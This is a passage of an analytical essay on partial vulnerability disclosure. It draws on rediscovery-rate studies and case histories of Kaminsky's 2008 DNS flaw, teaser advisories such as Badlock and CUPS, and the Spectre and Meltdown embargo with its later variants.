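The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest if nobody else is likely to find it. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) presents two estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered, which seem to disagree.

The first is from the research organisation RAND. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) defines the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. RAND studied 207 zero-day flaws from 2002 to 2016, all from a private research group whose stock RAND treated as similar to a government's. RAND put the collision rate at 5.7% a year and found that the average flaw survived 6.9 years before becoming public. CyberScoop reported that the rate was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

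The second estimate, by Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, counts duplicates among flaws found in four widely used pieces of software:

| Software | Period | Flaws in sample | Found more than once | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 2009–2016 | 1,739 | 108 | 6.2% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 473 | 81 | 17.1% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 85 | 2 | 2.4% |
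| All four | 2009–2016 | 2,649 | 268 | 10.1% |

They put the true rate at 10% to 15%, compared with 1% to 6% in earlier estimates.

RAND's rate is the chance per year that a flaw in a private stockpile becomes public, while the 10.1% is the share of a whole sample that more than one party found, over no fixed period. The flaws also differ. A group that keeps exploits for its own use has good reason to prefer obscure ones that will last. People who report flaws in Chrome or Android often examine the same code at the same time, perhaps with similar tools, so they are more likely to find the same flaws.

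Neither method can detect someone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet about it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made this objection to the RAND figures, which show how often flaws become public. (The VEP is the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it knows about.) A finder considering silence would instead need to know how often adversaries find flaws in secret.

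With that reservation, the RAND rate gives a value for λ. A chance of 5.7% a year is about 0.0011 a week, roughly one-eighteenth of the 0.02 in the basic example. Under silence, attackers would then have about a 2.9% chance of finding the method within 26 weeks. An announcement with h = 3 and s = 2 would raise their chance to 4.3% but cut expected exposed time from about 2.6 days to 2.0. These risks are much smaller than in the basic example, but the announcement changes them in the same directions.

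A low λ may make h larger. An announcement that attracts 20 more searchers increases their number elevenfold if only two people were looking for the flaw, but makes hardly any difference if thousands were, as with jailbreaks of a popular chatbot. So an announcement probably increases attackers' chances most when the flaw is obscure, which is also when staying silent would have worked best.

### From full disclosure to a bare announcement

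None of these studies isolates the effect of announcing only that a flaw exists, but they do suggest upper limits, because such an announcement should speed up each side less than full disclosure does. The net effect of partial disclosure depends on whether withholding the details reduces h more than it reduces s.

The reduction could be large for attackers. If a patch can make them 2.5 times as fast even when a public notice is already available, technical details matter a great deal to them. The effect on vendors is harder to judge. Some of the pressure would remain, because customers can complain about a flaw without understanding it. But as Bilge and Dumitras point out, supporters of full disclosure count on a rise in attacks to give vendors a reason to patch. A vendor that believes the details are secret may feel it can take its time.

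A rough calculation shows how quickly the case for announcing weakens as the vendor's response gets smaller. Suppose full disclosure has an s of 2.4, from the more generous reading of the patching data, and roughly breaks even on exposed time, as the intrusion alerts suggest. Its h would then be nearly 6. If a bare announcement kept half of the gain in speed, s would be 1.7, and exposed time would fall as long as h was below about 2.9. If it kept only a tenth, s would be 1.14 and h would have to stay below 1.3. These numbers are only a guide, because they combine two datasets from different years that measure different things.

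Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a greater effect on attacks when more flaws were being reported overall. They suggested that attackers may deliberately focus on the weeks when security staff are busiest. A finder who can choose when to announce a flaw should probably avoid those weeks, since an overworked security team will gain less from the warning.

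## What happened when researchers announced a flaw and kept the details back?

The DNS flaw of 2008 is an unusually well-measured example of partial disclosure because several groups tracked daily how many servers still lacked the patch. Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found the flaw early that year and spent months helping vendors prepare a patch in secret. On July 8 he announced the flaw and the patch together but withheld the method. He asked other researchers not to guess at it in public for about 30 days, but it became public after 13 days.

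### How forged answers get into a DNS server

To find a website's numeric address, a computer queries a DNS server, which usually belongs to the user's internet provider. If the server doesn't have the address, it queries other servers and stores their answer for a while. While it waits for that answer, anyone on the internet can send it a forged reply. The server therefore puts a random number, the transaction ID, in each query and accepts only the first reply with the same number. If that reply is forged, the server stores a false address and gives it to every user looking for that website until the entry expires. This is called cache poisoning. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) traces cases back to 1989.

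A transaction ID has 16 bits, so it has 65,536 possible values. By 2008 an attacker could send that many forgeries in a few seconds, but normally had only a moment before the real reply arrived. If the real reply arrived before a correct forgery, the attacker had to wait for the stored entry to expire, often for a day, before trying again. Kaminsky found a way to try again immediately. His test attacks took as little as ten seconds.

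The patch made each server send its questions from a randomly chosen port, one of a computer's numbered channels for network traffic. A forged reply now had to match the port as well as the transaction ID. In *Responsible Disclosure*, a case study for CERT, Faber (2008) estimates that this added about 14 bits, which multiplied the possible combinations by 16,384. An attacker had to guess one combination in about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) instead of one in 65,536.

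The patch made the attack much harder without removing the weakness. Edge (2008) reported in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* that a Linux developer poisoned a patched server in under ten hours on a fast local network. But the patch covered a whole class of attacks. Kaminsky knew of at least 15 ways to run the attack and suspected perhaps 20 more, and all the ones he knew of relied on guessing a number that was too short.

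### The announcement and the leak

Kaminsky first phoned Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most common DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in about 20 seconds and told him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone. CERT/CC heard about the flaw on March 19, and on March 31 a group of DNS experts met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a fix. CERT/CC then contacted roughly 150 vendors. It first surveyed them, without giving details, to find out which ones wrote their own DNS software, then sent a technical description and a timetable. Nothing leaked publicly during the 14 weeks between the meeting and the patch.

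Since attackers study patches, the group arranged for all vendors to release theirs on the same day. It also chose a patch, port randomisation, that would mask the flaw. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had built port randomisation into his own DNS software years earlier as a general precaution, so its sudden appearance everywhere else didn't point to any one new attack. Kaminsky described the patch as "a sledgehammer, by design" in a blog post that CircleID republished as *An Astonishing Collaboration*. He also promised that anyone who worked out the flaw and told him privately could join him on stage at the Defcon conference in August.

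Even so, the announcement revealed a lot. In *Patching Nameservers*, Lendl and Kaplan (2008), of Austria's national computer emergency team, note that the public advisories already said the attacker had to make the target send queries, forge the answers and guess a few numbers. Readers therefore knew which products had the flaw (almost all DNS servers), what category it belonged to and what the patch changed. They lacked only the trick that let an attacker try again without waiting.

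Many of the people who had to install the patch thought this was too much secrecy. Changing DNS software can disrupt a whole organisation, and the patch didn't work properly with some corporate firewalls. Bejtlich (2008), who advised managers on security, wrote on the Dailydave mailing list that he couldn't simply tell executives to "trust Dan". Some well-known researchers doubted that there was a new flaw. One of them, Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security, changed his mind after Kaminsky explained the details to him on a conference call.

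Halvar Flake, a German reverse engineer, objected to the request for silence. In *DNS Speculation*, Flake (2008) supposed that someone with an average security background would need N days to work out the flaw, and that a bright criminal with money at stake might need only N/4. If N were four, the criminal would have the attack after one day, while everyone else thought they had 30. Flake argued that public guessing would at least give people some idea of how large N was. On July 21 he posted his own guess, which he thought was almost certainly wrong. He had done almost no work on network protocols and had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text on DNS.

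Matasano had written a post to publish once the details were public. The company published it by mistake the same day, confirming that Flake had found the flaw. natron (2008) observed in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* that Flake's idea was close but incomplete, and that Matasano had supplied the rest. Matasano removed the post, but copies had already spread.

Attack code appeared two days later in Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing security, and four more public exploits followed by August 4. Faber dates the first confirmed attack to July 30. Someone had replaced Google's address on an AT&T server in Texas with the address of a page that loaded hidden advertisements. HD Moore, who reported the attack, said in Rapid7's *DNS Attacks in the Wild* (2008) that it had no operational impact. Kaminsky (2009) reports that by early 2009, poisoning had been detected on between 1% and 3% of the unpatched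 servers under observation, and that some of the attacks were attempts to steal passwords and other personal details.

### What the 13 days bought

Estimates of patching vary with the kind of machine. The first row below comes from people who chose to test their own servers on Kaminsky's website, as Claburn (2008) reported in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*. These people probably cared more about the flaw than most. The Austrian figures come from traffic logs, which also include people who never thought about the flaw. Lendl (2008) updated those figures a week after the leak.

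| Machines measured | Vulnerable at the start | Near the time of the leak | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-tested servers (Claburn) | 85% | Just over 50% (July 25) | |
| Home users (Faber) | 70% | 47% after the first weekend, then little change for a week | Patching complete by August 4 |
| Servers inside a monitored network (Faber) | 62% | About 10 points lower after a week | 25% after a month |
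| Busy Austrian servers (Lendl) | About 85% | 66% (July 21) | 62% (July 27) |
| The same servers, weighted by number of queries (Lendl) | | 50% (July 21) | 42% (July 27) |

So administrators had protected a substantial minority of machines when the details leaked, and the busiest servers were more likely to be protected than the rest. Kaminsky said he was glad of the 13 days. The first confirmed attack came on July 30, nine days after the leak. If Kaminsky had published everything on July 8 and attackers had needed the same nine days, attacks would have started around July 17. The share of protected servers in Faber's monitored network rose by about 8 percentage points a week, so this rough comparison suggests that the delay reduced the share exposed when attacks began by about 15 percentage points.

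The leak also provides a test of whether withholding details slows defenders, which the earlier statistics left open. After the leak, Kaminsky told administrators to patch that day and to stay late if necessary, and attack code was circulating by July 23. Patching in Austria apparently didn't speed up, as it should have if details create urgency. In the 13 days before the leak, servers responsible for 28% of queries had installed the patch, about 2.2 points a day. In the next six days the figure rose to 36%, about 1.3 points a day. Some slowing was likely anyway, because the most diligent administrators patch first and Lendl's method was slow to count recent patches. But there is no sign of a surge, and the number of servers patched each week in Faber's data stayed steady. Withholding the method seems to have slowed defenders very little.

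The evidence on attackers is less encouraging. Kaminsky revealed in August that a researcher named Pieter de Boer had found the flaw 51 hours after the announcement. In the slides for a later talk, *Black Ops 2008*, Kaminsky (2008) conceded that his attempt to stop people reverse-engineering the bug had failed. Before Kaminsky, the weakness had apparently gone unnoticed for about 25 years. If one discovery in 25 years is a fair guide to the rate before the announcement, and one in 51 hours to the rate after it, the hint multiplier h was over 4,000.

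That number is certainly too high. Others may have found the flaw earlier and kept quiet, and for much of those 25 years internet connections were too slow for anyone to bother looking. The patch gave clues beyond those in the announcement. But even a number a hundred times smaller would be above 40, far more than the 3 in the basic example of the race. This is probably close to the worst case, because the flaw was so obscure and the software so widely used.

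People disagreed at the time about whether the secret was still worth keeping by July 21. In *DNS "leak"*, Sotirov (2008) argued that Matasano had leaked nothing, because Flake had already published 95% of the attack, the rest was easy to guess, and a bug in that state is effectively public. The pseudonymous Parity (2008) replied that even Flake hadn't known whether the guess was viable, and that nobody outside Kaminsky's circle could tell whether it was Kaminsky's attack until Matasano confirmed it.

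Parity has the stronger argument about ordinary attackers. A criminal who read Flake's post would have had to correct it and build a working tool without knowing whether the idea was sound, and public attack code appeared only after the confirmation. Sotirov is closer to the truth about experts. If someone who hardly knew DNS could work out nearly all of the attack in a few evenings, the announcement and the patch together had left little for an expert to discover. Schneier (2008), in *Lesson From the DNS Bug*, thought that the details had undoubtedly reached criminals before the public leak. Faber's monitoring of underground chat channels doesn't show this. The main reaction he reports from July 8 is somebody typing "haha nice". But private use of the attack would leave few traces, and Kaminsky believed that victims generally kept quiet.

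Faber concluded that the disclosure had worked, that the planned 30 days would have been long enough, and that the early release of the details caused attacks before patching was complete. This fits the data fairly well, but it depends on defenders already having the patch on the day of the announcement, which was often not the case in later announcements. Here they had it, so the high h applied only to machines whose owners hadn't yet installed it.

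### When Kaminsky thought others should do the same

In October 2008 Kaminsky published *This Was Not What I Had In Mind*, a blog post about researchers and reporters who seemed to be treating the DNS announcement as a template. Kaminsky argued that partial disclosure makes sense only as "a call to arms", so anyone who announces a flaw without the details must be able to tell people what to do. For the DNS flaw, people needed to install a patch.

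He also regretted refusing at first to tell anyone else in the security industry what the bug was, and said he would never do that again. Finders can't vouch for their own bugs because they have worked too hard on them to be impartial. Without outside review, they may misjudge the severity or fail to anticipate which older bug others will think they have rediscovered. If they are wrong, every researcher who asks a vendor for a fix loses some credibility.

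His third worry was fraud. If nobody can check a claim, a dishonest company can invent a flaw and sell a product that protects against it. The company would do best never to tell the vendor, who might expose the lie, and to delay full disclosure as long as possible. Reporters who wait for a second source risk losing the story to a rival.

Two cases had prompted the post. The first was clickjacking, which could let a website take pictures through a visitor's camera. Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman had announced it without details because a vendor had asked for more time. Kaminsky thought the flaw was real and admired their cooperation with the vendor, but he thought they should have said nothing until the patch was ready. The second was a set of attacks on TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Robert E. Lee and Jack Louis said the attacks could knock computers offline,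 and the press reported a threat to the whole internet. Kaminsky didn't doubt that the attacks worked. But there was no patch to install, and the methods network operators already used against floods of hostile traffic would probably contain these attacks too. The first comment under his post was a guess at how the TCP attack worked.

He derived demanding criteria from these cases. A partial disclosure should concern a new flaw that threatens the network's stability in a way that existing defences don't handle. It is easier to justify for infrastructure, which people patch slowly. A vendor's refusal to cooperate doesn't justify it, because users can't write their own patch before somebody works out the attack. If that refusal forces a researcher to go public, the researcher should publish enough that the vendor can't deny the flaw, so the disclosure won't be partial.

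This last criterion conflicts with the most obvious use of a bare announcement, which is to pressure a vendor that ignores private reports. In the race model, an announcement could help if it brought the patch forward enough. Kaminsky in effect thought that attackers would usually win before that happened, which is understandable after the 51 hours.

To solve the problem of trust, he proposed a council of published researchers in the relevant field. They would examine, under a non-disclosure agreement, any bug that its finder called too dangerous to describe. He expected them to reject almost all of these claims. One reader, Adam Cecchetti, warned that a single false alarm would end the council's credibility, and that companies whose claims it rejected could set up rival councils to approve them.

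The DNS case also shows that people who are told the details of a flaw so that they can vouch for it may leak those details. Kaminsky had told Ptacek the details partly so that a respected sceptic would support the call to patch, and Ptacek's company later confirmed Flake's guess.

Another commenter questioned partial disclosure altogether, arguing that under full disclosure, attackers and the people who patch systems had started with the same information and tools. Under partial disclosure, the patchers had less to work with, while attackers still had "just enough information to go out and rediscover the bug". Kaminsky replied that his situation had been different because he had spent half a year arranging simultaneous patches, so people had something to act on from the first day. That is a persuasive defense of how he handled the DNS flaw, but he effectively conceded the objection for announcements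 that come before a fix.

### Four warnings that came before the details

A teaser advisory announces a serious flaw before the details, the patch or both are available. The four below differed widely in how much they gave readers to do.

| Warning | Lead time | What readers could do on the day | Leak or correct guess? | Did the severity match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badlock, 2016 | 21 days | Reserve the patch date | None known | No, for most observers |
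| OpenSSL, 2022 | 7 days | Find affected machines and reserve the patch date | None known | Slightly lower than announced |
| CUPS, 2024 | 3 days (nearly two weeks planned) | Almost nothing | Leaked | No |
| Drupal, 2018 | 7 days | Reserve a time slot and prepare to update | None known | Yes |

On March 22, 2016, the German company SerNet announced "a crucial security bug" in Windows and in Samba, free software that lets other systems share files with Windows machines. SerNet sold support for Samba and employed the developer who had found the bug, Stefan Metzmacher. The announcement came with a logo, a website and the name Badlock. The patches would follow on April 12. *Badlock revealed* (Sophos News, 2016) quotes the website's argument that people needed time to prepare because attackers would start using the flaw soon after the patches came out.

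Kaminsky told Wired that he couldn't see what people were supposed to do besides applaud or guess the flaw (reposted by CyberCureME as *Hype Around the Mysterious 'Badlock' Bug Raises Criticism*). He added that a public date makes it hard to postpone a patch if late testing reveals a problem. Chris Wysopal, of the security company Veracode, thought advance notice made sense for a flaw that was widespread, easy to exploit and seriously damaging. A week before the patch, Jericho (2016) noted in *Badlock* that system administrators still had nothing to act on.

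Outsiders started searching on the first day. A flaw common to Windows and Samba was likely to be in the protocol they shared, and the name Badlock suggested the code that locks files. *Bad Luck Over The Upcoming Badlock Vulnerability?* (Jericho, 2016) reports that David Litchfield put the odds of a leak or an independent discovery at 15 to 1. Neither became public before April 12. SerNet had chosen the name mostly because the web address was free, as heise online reported in *Badlock*, and many people had wasted their time examining the locking code. The flaw was in how both systems handled commands from other computers on the network. The misleading name may therefore have kept h down, though apparently by luck.

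To use Badlock, an attacker had to be inside the victim's network already, though many people had expected a flaw that would let outsiders take over computers remotely. Microsoft rated Badlock "important", one level below its top rating, while Red Hat, which distributes Linux, considered it critical. The warning's main practical benefit was probably that administrators could clear their schedules for the day of the patch, which Rapid7 mentioned in *On Badlock for Samba (CVE-2016-2118) and Windows (CVE-2016-0128)* (2016).

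The OpenSSL project develops a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. On October 25, 2022, it announced that version 3.0.7 would come out on November 1 and fix a critical flaw. Versions before 3.0 weren't affected. The announcement included very little about the flaw, but many organisations didn't know which of their products contained OpenSSL 3, and they could use the week to find out. Those that used only older versions could stop worrying. On release day the project lowered the rating from critical to high, after further analysis of how well common protections would block an attack.

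On September 23, 2024, the researcher Simone Margaritelli posted that attackers could run their own code on all Linux systems without logging in, that the flaw had a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, and that full details would follow in less than two weeks. The problem was in CUPS, the printing system on most Linux computers, but the post didn't mention printing. The details leaked, and Margaritelli published them on September 26, before vendors had patches ready. Margaritelli described an attack that combined several flaws and worked only on machines running a particular printer-discovery service, and only if someone then printed to the attacker's fake printer.

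Users could have protected themselves on September 23 by switching that service off if they had known which one it was, but telling them would also have told attackers where to look. This problem is common when there is no patch, because the most useful advice often names the faulty component. In the earlier library kiosk example, naming the component was one of the last steps before revealing the method. Kaminsky avoided this problem because his patch changed something general.

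Drupal is software for running websites. On March 21, 2018, its security team announced that it would release a fix for a highly critical flaw on March 28, between 18:00 and 19:30 UTC. It asked site owners to reserve that time because attackers might develop exploits within hours or days. The flaw let anyone who could visit an unpatched site take it over. Owners who installed the fix when it came out were already protected when public attack code appeared about two weeks later and widespread attacks followed.

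Drupal's notice comes closest to meeting Kaminsky's test, even though it came before the patch. It gave users a specific action to take at a specific time and revealed little except the product's name. In the model, the advance date did not speed up writing the patch, but it could shorten the time users took to install it, which is often the longer of the two steps. The Badlock announcement also gave a date, but three weeks ahead rather than one, and with extra hints about the flaw. The longer notice gave attackers more time to search for the flaw without giving administrators much more to do.

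### The cost of a false alarm

All of these warnings concerned real flaws, not inventions of the kind Kaminsky feared, but finders and vendors still overstated some of them. Badlock was "a nice security flaw", according to Open Source Security's *What happened with Badlock* (2016), and the Samba patch changed 227 files, but the flaw probably could never have matched the expectations that had built up over three weeks. Secrecy makes inflated expectations more likely, because people without the details tend to imagine the worst case. They also suspect the motives of whoever benefits. SerNet's chief executive publicly acknowledged that marketing was a side effect of the announcement, and some critics accused the developers of planting the bug.

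Researchers who announce a flaw and withhold the details can draw criticism even when the flaw is real. On the day Kaminsky finally explained the DNS flaw, a group of security researchers gave him an award for the most overhyped bug, and some experts who considered the flaw serious still disliked his pursuit of publicity.

Exaggerated warnings also draw attention away from accurate ones. Jericho counted 42 flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 that were disclosed in the two weeks after SerNet's announcement. Attackers could exploit ten of them remotely with code that was already public. None had a name or a website, and an administrator who spent those weeks reading about Badlock might well have missed them.

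One way to limit the damage is to give sceptics a separate reason to act, as Kaminsky did in his original request in July 2008. He invited them to assume that he had found nothing and that the announcement was a stunt. He argued that they should install the patch anyway, because it would also protect them against DNS weaknesses that other researchers had documented years before. An administrator could take that advice without believing him, and would have lost little if he had been wrong.

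## What did Spectre show about revealing a whole class of attack?

Spectre is a class of attacks on computer processors that researchers made public on January 3, 2018, along with a related flaw called Meltdown. Nobody has found a fix for Spectre comparable to Kaminsky's DNS patch, which made every version of his attack that he knew of much harder at once. Researchers announced another Spectre variant as recently as September 2026.

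### Why Spectre is a class

A program often reaches a point where the next step depends on a value in memory, which may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. Modern processors avoid this wait through speculative execution. The processor saves its state, predicts which way the program will go and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it restores the saved state and discards the work. Designers had assumed this was safe because the discarded work never affected the program's results.

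Kocher, Genkin and colleagues showed in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that the work a processor discards after a wrong prediction leaves traces. Suppose a clerk starts fetching a file before checking whether the visitor may see it. If the visitor has no permission, the clerk puts the file back but leaves the ladder at the shelf. In a processor, the trace is left in the cache, a small store of fast memory. An attacker causes the processor to make a wrong prediction while running another program, so that it briefly uses a secret. The attacker then infers the secret by checking which data has become quicker to read.

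The attack has two parts, causing the wrong speculation and reading the traces it leaves, and an attacker can vary both. Kocher and colleagues pointed this out in their first paper and suggested some variations, including one that misdirects the instructions a program uses to return from a subroutine. The underlying weakness is speculation, which processors rely on for speed.

Meltdown was closer to a single flaw. Certain Intel processors let a program speculatively read the memory of the kernel, the protected core of the operating system. Developers could block this by keeping the kernel's memory out of each program's reach, but this didn't protect against Spectre. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) listed three variants, two of Spectre plus Meltdown, and said each needed its own protection. However, several later attacks exploited shortcuts in Intel chips similar to the one behind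 Meltdown.

### Seven months of secrecy

Jann Horn of Google Project Zero reported the two Spectre variants to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and reported Meltdown before the end of July. Project Zero's usual 90-day disclosure period would have ended on August 30. Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that Project Zero extended the period to January 9, 2018, after consulting the companies working on fixes.

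Other people found the flaws during those months. A team at Graz University of Technology finished a working attack on December 3 and emailed Intel immediately. Intel replied nine days later that it already knew and gave the team a date for going public, according to Adafruit's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018), which reposts the start of an article from The Verge. Horn (2018) names ten other researchers who reported the flaws before the disclosure.

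If those ten represent at least two independent discoveries in 31 weeks, the rate is about 0.06 a week, three times the λ in the basic example of the race and nearly 60 times RAND's figure for stockpiled flaws. Spectre isn't a typical case, and these were researchers, not criminals. The model's constant λ also fits this case badly. Researchers had discussed the underlying issue in 1995, and then several teams found working attacks within months of each other, probably because they were building on the same recent work. Someone who finds a flaw and judges the risk of rediscovery by how long it has gone unnoticed may therefore badly underestimate that risk.

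### How outsiders worked it out

Linux developers write their code in public, so they needed a cover story for the Meltdown fix. The Graz researchers had already given them a good one by proposing KAISER, which separates kernel memory from programs, as a defence against a milder attack that reveals where the kernel keeps its data. Kaminsky's group had also used a general precaution as cover, but its vendors released their patches all at once, whereas the Linux patches were public from the end of October.

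The developers' speed revealed that they were fixing a security flaw. In *The current state of kernel page-table isolation*, on the news site LWN, Corbet (2017) noted that developers would ordinarily debate such a fundamental change for years, especially one that slowed computers by about 5%. Instead, many of the core developers were working on it, and preparatory patches had gone in at a stage normally reserved for important fixes. Corbet concluded on December 20 that it had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline."

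The most revealing clue came over Christmas, when an AMD engineer's post to a public mailing list identified the component at fault. The engineer explained that AMD processors didn't need the change because they didn't allow "speculative references" to protected memory.

On January 2, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) put the clues together. Developers had removed explanatory comments from the Linux code. Microsoft had put similar changes into test versions of Windows in November and December. Amazon had warned cloud customers about a major security update, and Microsoft planned to restart its own cloud machines on January 10. The article also cited a July blog post by Anders Fogh, who had tried to read kernel memory through speculative execution. He failed, but showed that speculation continued past the barrier that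 should have stopped it.

The next day a PhD student in Amsterdam had a program that read kernel memory, according to an update to *Kernel-memory-leaking Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign*, an article that m3griffi (2018) copied to a mailing list. Google published the same day, six days early, citing the press reports and growing speculation. Microsoft later told Congress, in a letter that SC Media quoted, that a working attack had appeared one week after the AMD comment.

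That week and the 51 hours it took someone to rediscover the DNS flaw are useful measurements of how much a hint helps. A less capable attacker would probably have needed more than a week, since the student belonged to one of the world's leading groups in this field. The week also overstates the effect of one comment, because the patches had been public for two months.

Outsiders had mainly reconstructed Meltdown. But the embargo covered all three variants, so when the simplest one leaked, Google published the whole class. Any embargo that covers both a single flaw and a wider class carries this risk, because outsiders who work out the most guessable flaw can force early disclosure of the rest.

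### Who had been left out

Project Zero told only the chip makers and left them to inform everyone else. The chip makers assumed Google already knew. TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018) reports that Google's own incident response team heard nothing for 45 days.

Others learned of the flaws later. In a talk covered by eWeek, the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said some kernel developers first heard rumours on October 25, and only because another large operating system vendor had pressed Intel to tell them. The developers of FreeBSD, a smaller free operating system, heard in late December. Intel briefed some cloud providers, but many smaller ones found out when the public did and had to work with each other on the fixes.

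Intel gave no advance warning to any US government cybersecurity agency. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* summarises letters from seven companies, none of which had notified CERT/CC or its government counterpart, US-CERT. At a Senate hearing on July 11, 2018, Senator John Thune said that only IBM had contacted the US government before the disclosure. He added that some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, had known in advance, according to webdevsketch's *Hearing "Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities"* (2018).

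Intel said in its defence that it told only companies that could help with the fixes. It had planned to brief governments before January 9. It argued that telling the operators of power stations or hospitals earlier wouldn't have produced fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely.

*Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) gave the Senate CERT/CC's view. Manion called the disclosure process "reasonably successful" but thought the vendors had put too much weight on preventing leaks. Many organisations spent considerable effort just trying to understand the flaws, which distracted them from problems that may have been more urgent. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of no leaks by the government's own response teams and only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had told.

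Manion has the better argument about governments. The clues that ended the embargo came from companies and developers who were already inside it, so excluding US-CERT did nothing to prevent them. Intel is right that more participants mean more risk, but it excluded some of the people least likely to leak. Arm seems to have eventually agreed with Manion, since it flew its chief architect to Washington to brief officials before the next variant became public in May 2018.

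Some of the fixes were also faulty. Intel's first processor updates made some machines unstable, and a Windows update stopped some AMD computers from starting. The first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 accidentally let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer, which was worse than Meltdown itself. Manion blamed this partly on the complexity of the flaws and partly on short notice. The race model includes only how soon a fix arrives, so a hurried patch like the Windows 7 one would count as a success.

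### What followed once the class was public

Bruce Schneier predicted in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security) that researchers, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals would start looking for flaws in processors, now that they knew it was a fruitful area. Researchers did. By August 2018, two teams had built attacks on return instructions, one of the variations that Kocher and colleagues had suggested in January. In November, another team found seven more attacks by systematically working through the possibilities (Schneier on Security, *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, 2018).

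Researchers have kept finding variants since then. The three most recent entries below come from 2025 and 2026.

| Made public | Attack | Found by | Cost of the fix in speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2018 | Speculative Store Bypass | Google Project Zero and Microsoft | 2–8%, according to Intel |
| August 2018 | Foreshadow | KU Leuven, and a second team from Israel, the US and Australia | Small on most PCs, more on some shared servers |
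| May 2019 | Data-sampling attacks (RIDL, Fallout, ZombieLoad) | Several teams, including Amsterdam and Graz | Up to 40% on Macs with every protection switched on |
| March 2022 | Branch History Injection | Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam | |
| July 2022 | Retbleed | ETH Zurich | 14% on AMD and 39% on Intel, according to the finders |
| August 2023 | Downfall | Daniel Moghimi, Google | Up to 50% for some tasks |
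| May 2025 | Branch Privilege Injection | ETH Zurich | Up to 2.7% |
| August 2026 | TONTOU | Two researchers at MIT | |
| September 2026 | Branch Target Reuse | Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam | |

Several of these attacks defeated the fix for an earlier one. In January 2018 Google protected its systems against one Spectre variant with a technique called Retpoline, which replaces vulnerable jumps in a program with return instructions. Google's *More details about mitigations for the CPU Speculative Execution issue* (2018) reported a "negligible impact on performance". Retbleed then showed that attackers could exploit the return instructions too on some processors, and the new fix slowed systems down much more.

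TONTOU continues the pattern by getting past defences that Intel and AMD had added against earlier attacks. It exploits the tiny interval between when the processor cleans its prediction records and when it uses them. Bada (2026), in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET*, reports that the researchers read a Linux password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a fix, while Intel chose to pay the finders a bounty. Branch Target Reuse affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It targets the software that translates programs into machine code as they run, which every major web browser contains (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*).

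The publicity around Spectre didn't reach some processor designers, or didn't persuade them. RISC-V is a newer, open processor design that many companies build on. In August 2026, researchers from KU Leuven and CISPA, a German security institute, showed that three commercial RISC-V processors were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) adds that software defences for other processors don't transfer directly. After eight years of public research, attackers had a list of attacks to try on these chips, but the chips' users had few of the protections that users of other processors had built up.

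### Why there have been so few known attacks

There is no well-documented case of criminals or spies stealing data with Spectre. Within a month of the disclosure, the German testing laboratory AV-TEST had collected 139 suspicious files related to the flaws, but most seemed to be versions of the researchers' demonstrations. In 2021 a French researcher found working Spectre attack code in a public malware database. The code apparently came from a commercial toolkit for security testers.

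One explanation is that the attacks are difficult. The attacker must already be running code on the target machine. Horn's demonstration against a shared server needed 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, and then read about 1,500 bytes a second. At that speed, copying the whole memory would take about 530 days, so an attacker has to know where to look. An attacker using a web page doesn't have to install anything, but *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes further obstacles to that approach, such as finding a reliable piece of code to exploit and keeping the processor speculating for long enough.

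Criminals also have easier options. Manion cited a count of more than 20,000 software vulnerabilities disclosed in 2017. Many of those let an attacker take over a machine, while Spectre only lets an attacker read data. Someone who can already run a program on a victim's computer may have little use for a slow way to read its memory.

Fixes must have helped too, especially in the large clouds, where strangers share machines and Spectre is most dangerous. But they can't be the whole explanation. A witness at the Senate hearing estimated that at least 25% of users don't install such patches, and no wave of attacks hit those users. After the DNS leak, by contrast, the first confirmed attack on an unpatched server came within nine days.

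Some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Spectre leaves little evidence, and *Characterizing the Variance Envelope* (2026) examines why detectors that work on one type of machine fail on others. Horn's measurements suggest that a patient attacker who knew what to look for could have taken a password or an encryption key without being detected. Communications of the ACM quoted one expert as saying "we have no idea" whether any country's intelligence agency had used the flaws before 2018.

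Ordinary criminals seem to have made little use of Spectre mainly because it is difficult and they have easier alternatives. Large-scale criminal use would probably have come to light even with poor detection, since tools leak and gangs get caught. A few attacks by an intelligence agency could easily have gone unnoticed. The recent attacks that read password data in minutes somewhat weaken the claim that difficulty deterred criminals, though experts spent years developing them.

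### Publishing the class together with the methods

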